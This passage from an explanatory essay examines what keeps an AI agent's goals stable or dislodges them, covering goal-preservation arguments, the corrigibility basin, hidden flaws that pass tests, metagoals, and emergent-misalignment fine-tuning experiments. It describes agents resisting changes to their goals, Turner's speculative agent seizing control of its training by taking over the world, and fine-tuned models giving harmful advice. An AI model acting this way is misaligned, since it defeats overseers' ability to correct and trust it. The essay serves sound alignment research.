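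The seven measurements could help distinguish these explanations. A person who answers carelessly should show low correlations between most neighbouring measurements. Steady change should leave neighbouring measurements similar but the first and last far apart. A flip should appear as one sharp break between two different but stable orders of values. But the measurements were one to three years apart, so a change that took eight months would look the same as one that took a night. Clinical psychologists have avoided this problem in studying depression by having patients report their symptoms weekly or more often, but no comparable record exists for values.

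## What keeps an artificial agent's goals in place, and what could dislodge them?

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes arguments that some forces would keep an agent's goals in place and others would dislodge them. Most of these arguments concern future agents that can make long plans, examine themselves and influence their own training. Very few of the forces have been measured, so the conclusions depend heavily on each argument's assumptions.

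Something can stay in place because it is hard to move or because it returns after being moved. A heavy crate on a flat floor resists a push, but once moved, it stays in its new position. A ball in a valley moves easily and then rolls back. Only the ball has an attractor and a basin. An agent's goals could be as hard to move as the crate and still end up anywhere after enough pushes.

### Agents that guard their present goals

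Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal-directed system will protect its goals or, as Christiano (2017) quotes him in *Corrigibility*, that "almost all systems [will] protect their utility functions from modification". A utility function scores every outcome, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can.

Suppose an agent wants to plant trees and can install an upgrade that would make it want to build car parks. It judges the upgrade by its current goal. A future self that wanted to build car parks would plant fewer trees, so the agent turns the upgrade down.

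This reasoning works only if the agent foresees that an event will change its goal, can avoid the event, cares about what happens afterwards, and has no separate wish about what its goal should be. A language model whose developers decide to retrain it usually has little influence over that decision, even if it foresees the change.

Even when all these conditions hold, the agent resembles the crate, because it defends whatever goals it has now. If a disturbance gets past its defences and leaves it wanting mostly trees and a few car parks, it will defend that mixture from then on. Under random disturbances its goals therefore follow a random walk, and blocking 99 out of every 100 only makes the walk a hundred times slower. A second agent blocks nothing, but after each disturbance it moves its goals a tenth of the way back to where they started. If the disturbances have size 0.1, its goals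 typically stay about 0.23 from their starting point, however long the disturbances continue. In the long run, a weak pull back to the original goals therefore protects them better than blocking almost every disturbance but never correcting the ones that get through.

### Motives that defend themselves

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) tells a detailed and openly speculative story about training an agent to make diamonds, a simpler target than human values. He relies on shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of shards, or learned influences on its decisions that are each active in certain situations. Training strengthens a shard when acting on it leads to reward.

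In the story, the agent gets rewards for approaching diamonds, and training strengthens whatever inside it led to the approach. Once an inclination towards diamonds guides its behaviour, further rewards mostly strengthen that inclination and do little to strengthen competing ones. Turner calls this "job security" for the agent's concept of a diamond. This effect corresponds to r in the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips, because the more the agent leans towards diamonds, the more its training pushes it that way. The agent doesn't have to understand the mechanism for it to work, but it lasts only as long as diamonds keep bringing rewards.

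Later, the agent learns enough about its own training to predict how experiences would change it. It then rejects any plan that it knows would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. This is Omohundro's argument applied to the strongest of an agent's many motives. Turner adds that the agent might install tripwires that restore an earlier saved version of itself when its values have moved too far. These would reverse changes that had already happened, but the agent would need to control its own training. In the story, it gets that control by taking over the world, which Turner allows because the exercise is only about diamonds.

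peligrietzer, a writer on LessWrong, describes a protection that needs much less foresight. An agent tries something new, such as taking ketamine before studying maths, and finds it very rewarding. The same attempt teaches the agent about consequences that its established motives oppose. Since a single reward creates only a weak inclination, the established motives can overrule it.

Suppose each reward adds 0.1 to the strength of the new inclination, and the old motives oppose it with a strength of 1. After one attempt, the inclination has a strength of 0.1 and is too weak to override the old motives. If the bad consequences become apparent only after fifteen attempts, the inclination has by then reached 1.5 and overrides them. So this mechanism creates a basin whose edge depends on how late the harm becomes apparent. peligrietzer also proposes a machine-learning experiment to test the mechanism.

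None of these protections does much to prevent slow change in an agent with several goals. Suppose an agent gives speed and safety equal weights of 0.5 and divides its effort between them. Returns are logarithmic, so the best share of effort for each goal equals its weight. If the weight of speed jumped from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent would lose 0.22 units of utility, judged by its present goals. If the weight moved from 0.50 to 0.51, it would lose only 0.0002, because small errors hardly matter near the best division of effort. Thirty such moves also bring the weight to 0.8, but the losses total only about 0.007 if the agent judges each move by the goals it has at the time. An agent willing to give up 0.001 units to prevent any one change would therefore block the jump but allow all thirty small moves.

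More generally, when returns vary smoothly, the loss from a small shift in the weights grows with the square of its size, so an agent has very little reason to resist each step of a slow shift. An agent that foresaw the whole series could add up the steps and resist the first one, but slow change is often hard to foresee. It is also unclear which part of the agent would resist. The motive for speed gives the agent a reason to protect speed, but not the balance. Turner himself worries that some shards might stage an "internal coup" by pushing for quick self-modification that harms the others.

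### Means that become ends

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call it "intrinsification" when an agent comes to want for its own sake something it first wanted as a means to something else. For example, a shopkeeper who saves to retire by the sea may prefer to keep saving once he has enough money.

Training by reward could easily have this effect. Suppose an agent earns a thousand rewards on tasks with ten different ends, a hundred for each end. If gaining control of resources helped with every task, training has strengthened that habit a thousand times and the pursuit of each end only a hundred times. Turner's agent comes to value power in this way. Its interest in diamonds remains stronger because Turner arranged for every rewarded task to end with a diamond. For a general-purpose assistant, the nearest equivalent to the diamond would be helping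 the user, and it's unclear whether training strengthens that aim or the many habits that usually go with it.

Intrinsification is hard to notice while it is happening, because the agent behaves the same way whether it wants resources for the task or for their own sake. An experimenter would have to separate the two motives, for example by offering the agent extra resources that it can get only by doing worse at the task, and repeat the offer at intervals during training.

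The first of these measurements matters as much as the later ones, because developers can also build in the confusion between means and ends from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will bring it about. An agent trained on such a function has learned the wrong goal rather than drifted from the right one, and without an early measurement nobody could tell which had happened.

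A new environment can change an agent's values even if nobody rewards it for anything new. Values learned in familiar situations don't settle every unfamiliar one. When they don't, an old habit or whichever motive happens to be active may decide, and the agent may go on as it began. A hospital's scheduling system may balance patients' comfort against cost quite sensibly in ordinary weeks, then face an epidemic in which it has to ration beds. The rule it improvises in the first week could still be in force years later, although nobody would have approved it beforehand. Turner lists a similar danger for his agent, whose desire for power might be more active in use than it was during training. An agent that anticipated the problem could enter new situations slowly, but until it is capable of that, even an agent with good values is at risk. (The same thing can happen when an agent chooses the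 goals of its successor.)

### The corrigibility basin

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it is willing to accept correction. Christiano uses the word broadly, for an agent that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that this kind of corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will become more so.

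Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals has an exception. An agent that tries to do what its overseer currently wants, including what the overseer wants to happen to the agent itself, has no reason to resist if the overseer wants to change its goals. Omohundro treated preferences about one's own utility function as unusual, but Christiano suspects they will be normal in powerful AI systems, as they are in people.

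Christiano then considers an agent that has learned the overseer's preferences slightly wrong. Most agents would pass the error on to the systems they build. A corrigible agent wants those systems to share the overseer's preferences rather than its own. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it can work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Successive systems would then resemble someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. Drift would be harmless unless it grew large enough to destroy corrigibility, and Christiano concludes that people can consider separate possible failures instead of worrying about every small disturbance.

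He doesn't extend this to agents that accept correction only because it serves their other goals. If such an agent's long-term values differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the agent stops accepting correction. The basin therefore depends on why the agent accepts correction, which is hard to tell from its behaviour.

A rough model shows how the size of the basin depends on the rate of new errors. Let e be the agent's error, from 0 for perfect understanding of its overseers to 1 for an agent that no longer accepts any correction. Each round of improvement removes 0.4·e·(1 − e), which is small both when there is little to correct and when the agent won't cooperate. Each round also adds new error, n, because a more capable agent meets new situations.

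| New error per round, n | Error settles at | Basin ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| more than 0.10 | nowhere | no basin |

With n at 0.03, nearly every agent ends up close to what its overseers want. As n rises, the resting point and the edge of the basin move closer together, meeting at 0.5 when n is 0.10. Beyond that, the error grows until correction stops working. The numbers are invented, but whatever the values, the claim holds only if correction outpaces new mistakes. Much of the restoring force in the model comes from the overseers. The agent has to let them act, but its cooperation won't be enough if they stop correcting it or correct it badly.

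Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. He argues that it is almost the only useful goal that an agent wouldn't protect from change, so nearly corrigible agents should help their makers improve them. But an agent that doesn't defend its corrigibility will also let a careless overseer remove it. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He has since accepted that the picture of a basin, in which nearly corrigible agents move toward full corrigibility, hides a serious difficulty in his plan.

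Another doubt arises because an agent can change in so many directions. A state is an attractor only if something pulls the system back to it from every direction, and a neural network has billions of adjustable numbers. A natural reply is that training moves a network in relatively few of these directions, so only those matter. Christiano's view is similar. He concedes that some small changes would certainly push an agent off course, but hopes for designs in which the probable changes would not. On that view, whether the basin is broad depends on which disturbances the agent will encounter.

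### A ship tested on a lake

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, challenges the idea on this point. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test their ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests reveal leaks and poor handling, which the builders fix, until the only weaknesses left are those that a storm would expose. Good shipbuilders address these by calculating the stresses of a storm, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

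An AI system's goals may come under severe strain only after it has helped to run perhaps ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen suggests several flaws that could stay hidden until then. For example, an agent might defer to an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every early test, then stop deferring once it knew more than anyone. Gillen thinks current training methods make this worse, because developers usually remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it and can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test.

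In the rough model above, correction therefore reduces only visible error, and hidden error keeps accumulating. Gillen concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by working through imagined designs and counting the ways they could pass every test and still go wrong. He admits that this method can bias the estimate in either direction, because a search for flaws can turn up implausible ones and miss real ones. He argues persuasively that testing can't catch every flaw, but that doesn't make failure nearly certain, because nobody knows how many hidden flaws a real system would have or how serious they would be.

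In the comments, one reader asked why an AI system couldn't notice a problem as it arose and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed this could happen but expects most such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. Another reader replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the religious analogy but pointed out that each stage can itself be a slow build-up followed by a crisis. The disagreement resembles the one about human conversion and matters for the same reason, since overseers have a chance to intervene if the change takes months.

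Gillen's storm is related to what Nate Soares calls the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to extend with them. This need not be a change in values. In the comments, Gillen describes most of the changes he has in mind as the agent coming to understand its underlying motives better. In that case the goal was wrong from the beginning and only its effects are sudden. Overseers would face the same danger either way, but strengthening the agent's attachment to its existing goals would help against a real change of values and make a wrongly learned goal worse. Nor does Gillen think speed is essential, because a slow transition would be just as bad if people couldn't see what was going wrong. (Whether a sudden change would give any warning is a separate question.)

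### When the concepts change

An agent states its goals in terms of what it believes exists, so a change in those beliefs can leave a goal without a clear meaning. Suppose a diplomat has sworn to serve her country, and the country splits in two. Her oath, which was clear before the split, could now apply to either state, both or neither. She has to choose, and two diplomats with the same record of loyalty could choose differently.

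Turner leaves a version of this as an open question. His agent values being near diamonds and at first believes it is a robot with a body. It then discovers that it is a program spread across a server farm. It's unclear what "near" would then mean to it, or whether the value would still influence its decisions. An agent is likely to make more discoveries of this kind as it gets better at understanding itself.

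Philosophical arguments might have a similar effect. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider arguments that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs without regard to their truth, so people should revise them drastically. They propose testing AI systems with such arguments, reasoning that a system that abandons its values on hearing one is probably vulnerable in other ways.

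A change of concepts can be as abrupt as a flip without having the same structure. The equation for slow shifts and sudden flips describes a state moving over a landscape, but a change of concepts alters the set of possible states on which that landscape is defined, so the equation's account of thresholds may not apply. The change may also be easier to reverse. If the diplomat learned that the news of the split was false, she could resume her old loyalty, unless she had already built a new life around her choice.

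### Stepping back too far

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how becoming better at planning could disrupt an agent's goals. The paper calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would preserve that property when free to modify itself. Alignment that isn't reflectively stable could still last a long time, as long as the system never examined it.

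An agent on a long task has a stack of aims, perhaps with "help the company" at the top, "repair the billing program" below it and "rewrite this function" at the bottom. When the work stalls, the agent has to step back, drop some of the lower aims and think again. Lucassen and colleagues propose that it should do this when reconsidering some item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. They call this criterion counterfactual priority change. An agent that steps back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and one that steps back later wastes time on a plan it is going to drop.

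They therefore expect more capable agents to come closer to this criterion, which also applies to the goal at the top of the stack. Suppose that goal is "help the company", and the agent would drop it if it ever thought about whether to keep it. To meet the criterion, the agent would have to think about it. It would then drop the goal and change everything below it, so it would become misaligned just as its planning improved.

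This requires an agent that steps back when the criterion for doing so is met, and that has high-level preferences it would change on examination. Lucassen and colleagues treat both as risk factors. Omohundro's argument seems to exclude the second, because an agent that judges a goal by that same goal will always approve it. The top-level goal can fail only if the agent has some other standard to judge it by, such as a competing motive or a wish to be consistent. The whole argument therefore depends on whether trained models have such a standard, and which of their aims would fail it.

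Lucassen and colleagues ran preliminary tests on OpenAI language models that are now several generations old. In the first, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations, starting by factoring. The equations couldn't be factored neatly, so the models had to switch to the quadratic formula. The experimenters interrupted the working at regular intervals and asked whether it was time to change approach. GPT-4 became markedly more likely to answer yes just before it switched, as the criterion predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. However, the answers varied noticeably with the wording of the question, and the experimenters had no good way to choose among the wordings.

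A second test measured how well models changed their plans in response to new information. They chose repeatedly among three levers whose payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. No model settled reliably on the best lever, and the ability to switch showed no obvious trend with model size.

The third test looked for inconsistent preferences. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compared pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and the experimenters searched for cycles, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the experimenters pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

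Lucassen and colleagues read these results as a tentative sign that both risk factors grow with capability, though no model in these tests abandoned a high-level goal. The evidence for the first is reasonable but thin, since it comes from two models and one type of problem. The evidence for the second is weaker. Making a ranking of cards consistent is very different from giving up honesty or obedience, and a wish for consistency could just as well lead a model to remove whatever conflicts with its good values. Lucassen and colleagues also acknowledge that the fall in the number of cycles could mean either that models are approaching a stable willingness to accept correction or that they are on their way to losing it.

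### A goal about goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, tries to design a mechanism that pulls an agent's goals back when they drift. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most tasks.) He doubts that fixed rules or unchangeable parts would constrain a system that can rewrite itself, so he would rather give it a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

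One such metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by a fixed factor:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

Here G(t) stands for the agent's goals at time t, N is an interval of time, and d measures the distance between two sets of goals. If the first change has size 1, all the changes add up to at most 1/(1 − c), which is 2 when c = 0.5 and 10 when c = 0.9. In practice, random events would keep disturbing the goals, and Goertzel expects them to settle into small, steady fluctuations.

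He bases this on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule moves each point in a space to a point in the same space, and brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Under a mild technical condition on the space, applying the rule repeatedly leads to the same resting point from every starting point. An agent whose goals changed according to such a rule would have a single attractor, with a basin that included every possible set of goals.

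But the metagoal doesn't guarantee a rule of that kind. Suppose two agents have goals that lie on a line, and each agent halves the size of every successive change. The first starts at 0, moves to 1, then to 1.5, and ends up near 2. The second starts at 10, moves to 11, then to 11.5, and ends up near 12. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, yet they stay exactly 10 apart. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would on average bring different agents closer together, but he only sketches the argument, and this example shows that it needs a further assumption. On its own, the metagoal slows changes in an agent's goals but doesn't pull them back towards any particular point, as the restoring force he compares it to would.

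Goertzel's alternative lets goals keep changing, but by no more than a distance k in each interval. This rules out larger jumps but still allows unlimited slow change, since a thousand changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 10. That might be a good tradeoff for many purposes, because people can watch a slow change and object to it.

For this version he appeals to Schauder's theorem, which needs three assumptions. Continuity means that small changes in the system's past lead to small changes in its future. Convexity means that any weighted average of two possible states is also a possible state. Compactness means roughly that a finite set of typical states comes close to every state the system could reach, which limited hardware might ensure. The theorem then guarantees that at least one state stays as it is, but not that other states move towards it. For example, in the equation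 for slow shifts and sudden flips, with r = 1 and no pressure, the top of the ridge is also a resting point, but the slightest push sends the agent away from it.

The states in Goertzel's argument are also probability distributions over what the system might be doing. An agent that switched between two opposite sets of goals, spending half its time with each, could have a constant distribution. So a fixed point of this kind doesn't show that the agent's goals are steady, which is why a separate limit, k, is needed to ensure that they are.

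Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches and aims to bias a system towards stability, not to guarantee it. He lists ways the first argument could fail, including a metagoal too weak to matter, rare but extreme events, a misleading measure of distance, self-modifications that gradually erode the metagoal, and the existence of several attractors, the condition under which sudden flips occur.

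### Which arguments lead to a basin

Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent's goals will be hard to change, but not that the agent would return to them after a change. Three more modest mechanisms would produce a return, or at least counteract small disturbances. Established motives can overrule weak new ones, unless the harm from the new ones shows too late. Training keeps strengthening a motive that already earns rewards, until the pattern of rewards changes. An agent that stores a copy of its old goals can also go back to it, provided it can tell that it has drifted.

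Christiano gives a good reason to expect correction to pull a corrigible agent in the right direction, but he assumes that the pull is strong enough to outpace new and hidden mistakes, just as Gillen assumes that it is not. Goertzel's metagoals create a basin of attraction only if the system already brings different sets of goals together. An experimenter could measure such a pull by slightly shifting a trained model's values, continuing its ordinary training and checking whether the values return.

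## Does further training change a model's values smoothly or in jumps?

The best measurements so far suggest that further training changes a language model's values smoothly, though sometimes very fast. In the most closely watched experiment, researchers fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a small, chosen set of examples of bad computer code. Its tendency to give harmful answers on other subjects then rose steadily, with no visible jump. Jumps are possible in theory, and small networks show them when they learn arithmetic. But the main experiments on values have not included the tests needed to distinguish a sudden flip from a steep but smooth change.

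### How steady training can produce an abrupt change

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step usually lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why the model's behaviour may nevertheless change in jumps.

The theory deals with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters. It gives every possible setting a weight, according to how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it fits the examples so far. Settings that solve the problem in a similar way form a region, and after n examples most of the weight lies in the region with the lowest value of

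n·L + λ·log n

Here L is the lowest average loss per example in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ measures the effective complexity of the region's solution. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of parameters that the solution has to fix at particular values.

Poor fit adds the same penalty with every example, so n·L grows in proportion to n. Complexity also adds a penalty, because more examples leave less room for error in each parameter that a solution fixes. After n examples, that room has shrunk to roughly 1/√n, so a solution that fixes ten parameters occupies only about 1/n⁵ of the space it might have had. The complexity penalty, λ·log n, is the negative logarithm of that fraction, which is 5·log n, so λ = 5.

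Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 5 higher. The table compares the two as the number of examples grows.

| Examples, n | Gain in fit, 0.01·n | Cost of complexity, 5·log n | Weight on the complex solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | almost 0 |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 0.004% |
| 3,670 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 1.3% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50% |
| 4,670 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 99% |

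The complex solution takes over near n = 4,170. It has almost no weight for thousands of examples, then gains nearly all of it within about a thousand more, although the new examples are no different from the old ones.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) expresses the same competition as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights. In the example, the log-odds rise smoothly from −10 at 3,000 examples to 0 at 4,170. The weight changes abruptly only because a smooth rise in log-odds produces a steep rise in probability.

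The formula is an approximation for large n. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning computer programs, warns that the smaller terms it leaves out can also matter. In the example, a constant penalty of 5 on the complex solution would delay the switch to it until about 4,730 examples.

A Bayesian learner also has no hysteresis. Its weights depend only on its prior assumptions and the examples it has, so if someone took away a thousand examples, it would return to the simple solution at the same point where it had left it. Training can therefore produce an abrupt change without two stable states.

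### From Bayesian learning to real training

Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step depends only on the current parameters, so a better solution elsewhere has no effect until training reaches it. A model could therefore stay at the simple solution long after 4,170 examples, or never leave it.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds of learning in a very small network. The network has to compress six numbers into two and then restore them, and many of its solutions have the shape of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the numbers, while a hexagon represents all six. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises λ from 7 to 8.5, because the hexagon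 fixes three more parameters.

Chen and colleagues simulated Bayesian learning and observed the main transition that the theory predicts. Under gradient descent, the loss often stayed level and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated complexity jumped with each drop. They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies every such drop.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) later tested whether differences in n·L + λ·log n predict how long a network takes to change from one solution to another, and found mixed evidence. Its two test cases were the kind of network that Chen and colleagues studied and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), which is a standard case of grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only after much more training begins to get new examples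 right. Researchers first described grokking in 2022, and it did much to make sudden change during training a popular subject.

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes formal and experimental work linking some jumps in training to bifurcations in networks that feed their own output or internal state back into themselves. The network's parameters act as the control parameter. Training changes them smoothly until, at a critical value, the network's activity gains or loses an attractor. These examples show that gradient descent can produce abrupt change, but they concern skills, and usually small networks.

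### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. For example, when a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, it might suggest hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

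This effect is called emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* uses "emergent" to mean that the behaviour appears in larger models but not in smaller ones. The rate of misaligned behaviour was about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini. The term does not describe how suddenly the behaviour appears during training.

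It is debatable whether the model's values changed. The harmful behaviour was broad, since the fine-tuned models were also more willing to deceive and did worse on a test of ethical choices in stories. The apparent motive in the training data mattered too. Training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. But four in five answers were still acceptable, and the model gave more harmful answers when it had to write them in the format of computer code. Behaviour that depends on format in this way is hard to describe in terms of values.

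Betley and colleagues then looked at how the change develops. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that they could save and examine at any stage. They fine-tuned some copies on insecure code and others on secure code, using five random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training), and tested them every 10 training steps.

The experimenters collected 1,000 answers to each question and counted the misaligned ones. Since these were rare, they also measured the log-probability of a misaligned choice, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For example, they might start an answer with advice to consider hiring somebody, then compare how likely the model was to continue with "therapist" or "hitman". This measure can detect a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which a sample of 1,000 answers would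 probably miss.

For about the first 40 steps, the log-probabilities changed rapidly in both groups. After that, the log-probability of misaligned choices kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code, but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code.

Step 40 marks when the difference between the two groups became visible, and the rise afterwards was steady, so it was not a tipping point. The rapid change at the beginning was probably an adjustment to coding data in general, since secure code caused it too. Before step 40, the two groups had already begun to differ in how securely they wrote code, so the broad misalignment became visible only after the narrow difference in coding.

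The supplement nevertheless calls emergent misalignment a "distinct category of phase-transition", based on two comparisons with grokking. Removing weight decay, a mild pressure towards smaller parameters, makes grokking less likely but did not alter the rise in misalignment. Grokking also typically needs many passes through the data, whereas the log-probability of misaligned choices reached a plateau when training continued beyond one pass. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment isn't grokking but weak evidence that it is a phase transition, because a slow shift can also look like a steady rise to a plateau.

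The smooth curves aren't conclusive either, because they are averages over five runs and several questions. Averaging could hide jumps that happened at different steps, as in the example of the two villages. Separate curves for each run and question would be more informative.

### Jumps that come from the measure

A smooth change can also be mistaken for a jump. Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise by 1 from each test to the next.

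| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Misaligned answers | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Someone who asked the model fifty questions at each test would probably see no problems in the first two or three tests and then suddenly see many, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate throughout.

Cut-off points can have an even stronger effect. Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose a model's average score fell from 45 to 25, dropping 5 points between tests, while its individual answers usually scored within about 5 points of the average. The share of misaligned answers would go from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and then 84%. The average would have fallen steadily, and the steep rise would come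 from the choice of 30 as the cut-off.

Researchers had reported that some abilities of language models, such as adding long numbers, were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from strict scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each digit right improves from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. A score that gives credit for each correct digit improves steadily instead.

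Their argument concerns models of different sizes, but it applies equally to one model at different stages of training. A jump on a strict measure is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model, though some jumps may be real. A sudden rise in dangerous advice also harms users even if the log-odds changed smoothly. It is sensible to plot both the percentages and the log-odds. If the percentages curve steeply but the log-odds follow a straight line, there is no sign of a flip, while an abrupt break in both needs an explanation other than the choice of measure.

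### Misalignment follows the training loss

If training had two separate solutions, one broadly misaligned and one not, some training method might lead to the better one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for that better solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned several open models on bad advice about money, medicine and other subjects, and compared the loss on this data with how harmful the models' answers were elsewhere.

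In most cases, misalignment grew by roughly the same amount each time the loss halved. For example, if a drop in loss from 1 to 0.5 lowered a model's alignment score by ten points, a further drop to 0.25 would lower it by about ten more. There were fluctuations, and in some runs the loss dropped so fast that the curve showed little. But the change was generally gradual, and the better a model learned the bad advice, the worse it usually behaved in general.

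A further experiment varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each stage. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice in runs of about 300 steps. The steps shrank steadily in some runs and grew and shrank in cycles in others, and the warm-up period also varied. The aim was to find two runs where one had both a lower loss and a clearly better alignment score than the other, which might mean it had reached a different solution.

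Zhang and colleagues found no better-aligned solution at equal loss. With only 24 test questions, the largest difference between solutions at equal loss was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but most of that gap came from testing too few questions. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and to about 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour.

This makes an easily reached alternative unlikely, at least for that model and those data. It is weaker evidence against a second attractor in general, because all the runs started from the same model and so in the same basin. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs may have reached different solutions that were all equally misaligned.

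The experiments also raise doubts about what the scores measure. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions posted online. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even training on the most upvoted ones caused some. Perhaps any narrow training makes a model forget part of its earlier safety training. If so, some of the decline in these experiments comes from losing good habits rather than acquiring bad values.

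Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others showing that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. Singular learning theory suggests a possible reason. Suppose a simple solution gives bad advice about everything, while a more complex one gives bad advice only about money. If all the training examples are about money, both solutions fit equally well and differ only in the complexity penalty λ·log n, which is larger for the complex one. That gap grows with the number of examples, n, so more examples about money would only strengthen the preference for general misalignment. Examples of good advice on other subjects would raise the general solution's loss, and with enough of them training should favor the narrow one. This argument is an analogy because it applies a Bayesian formula to gradient descent, and it also assumes that the general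 solution is simpler.

Researchers looking for a flip also need a good order parameter, a single measured quantity that shows which state the model is in. Betley and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues have found a candidate in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One direction in the space of activations distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones, and removing it greatly reduces the misaligned behaviour. Researchers could track movement along this direction throughout training without collecting thousands of answers. That movement could serve as x in the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips, though it would not supply r.

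### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Ordinary development also changes a model's values, though fine-tuning on bad examples is an extreme case. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces when these changes happen. It defines "value drift" as any change, intended or not, in the values a model expresses during training.

The researchers followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through two common training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind preferred by people, or by a program standing in for them. At intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

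Most of the change in expressed values came from supervised fine-tuning. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training it instead on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of support by 0.15. The models took on the stances of their data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes were probably accidental.

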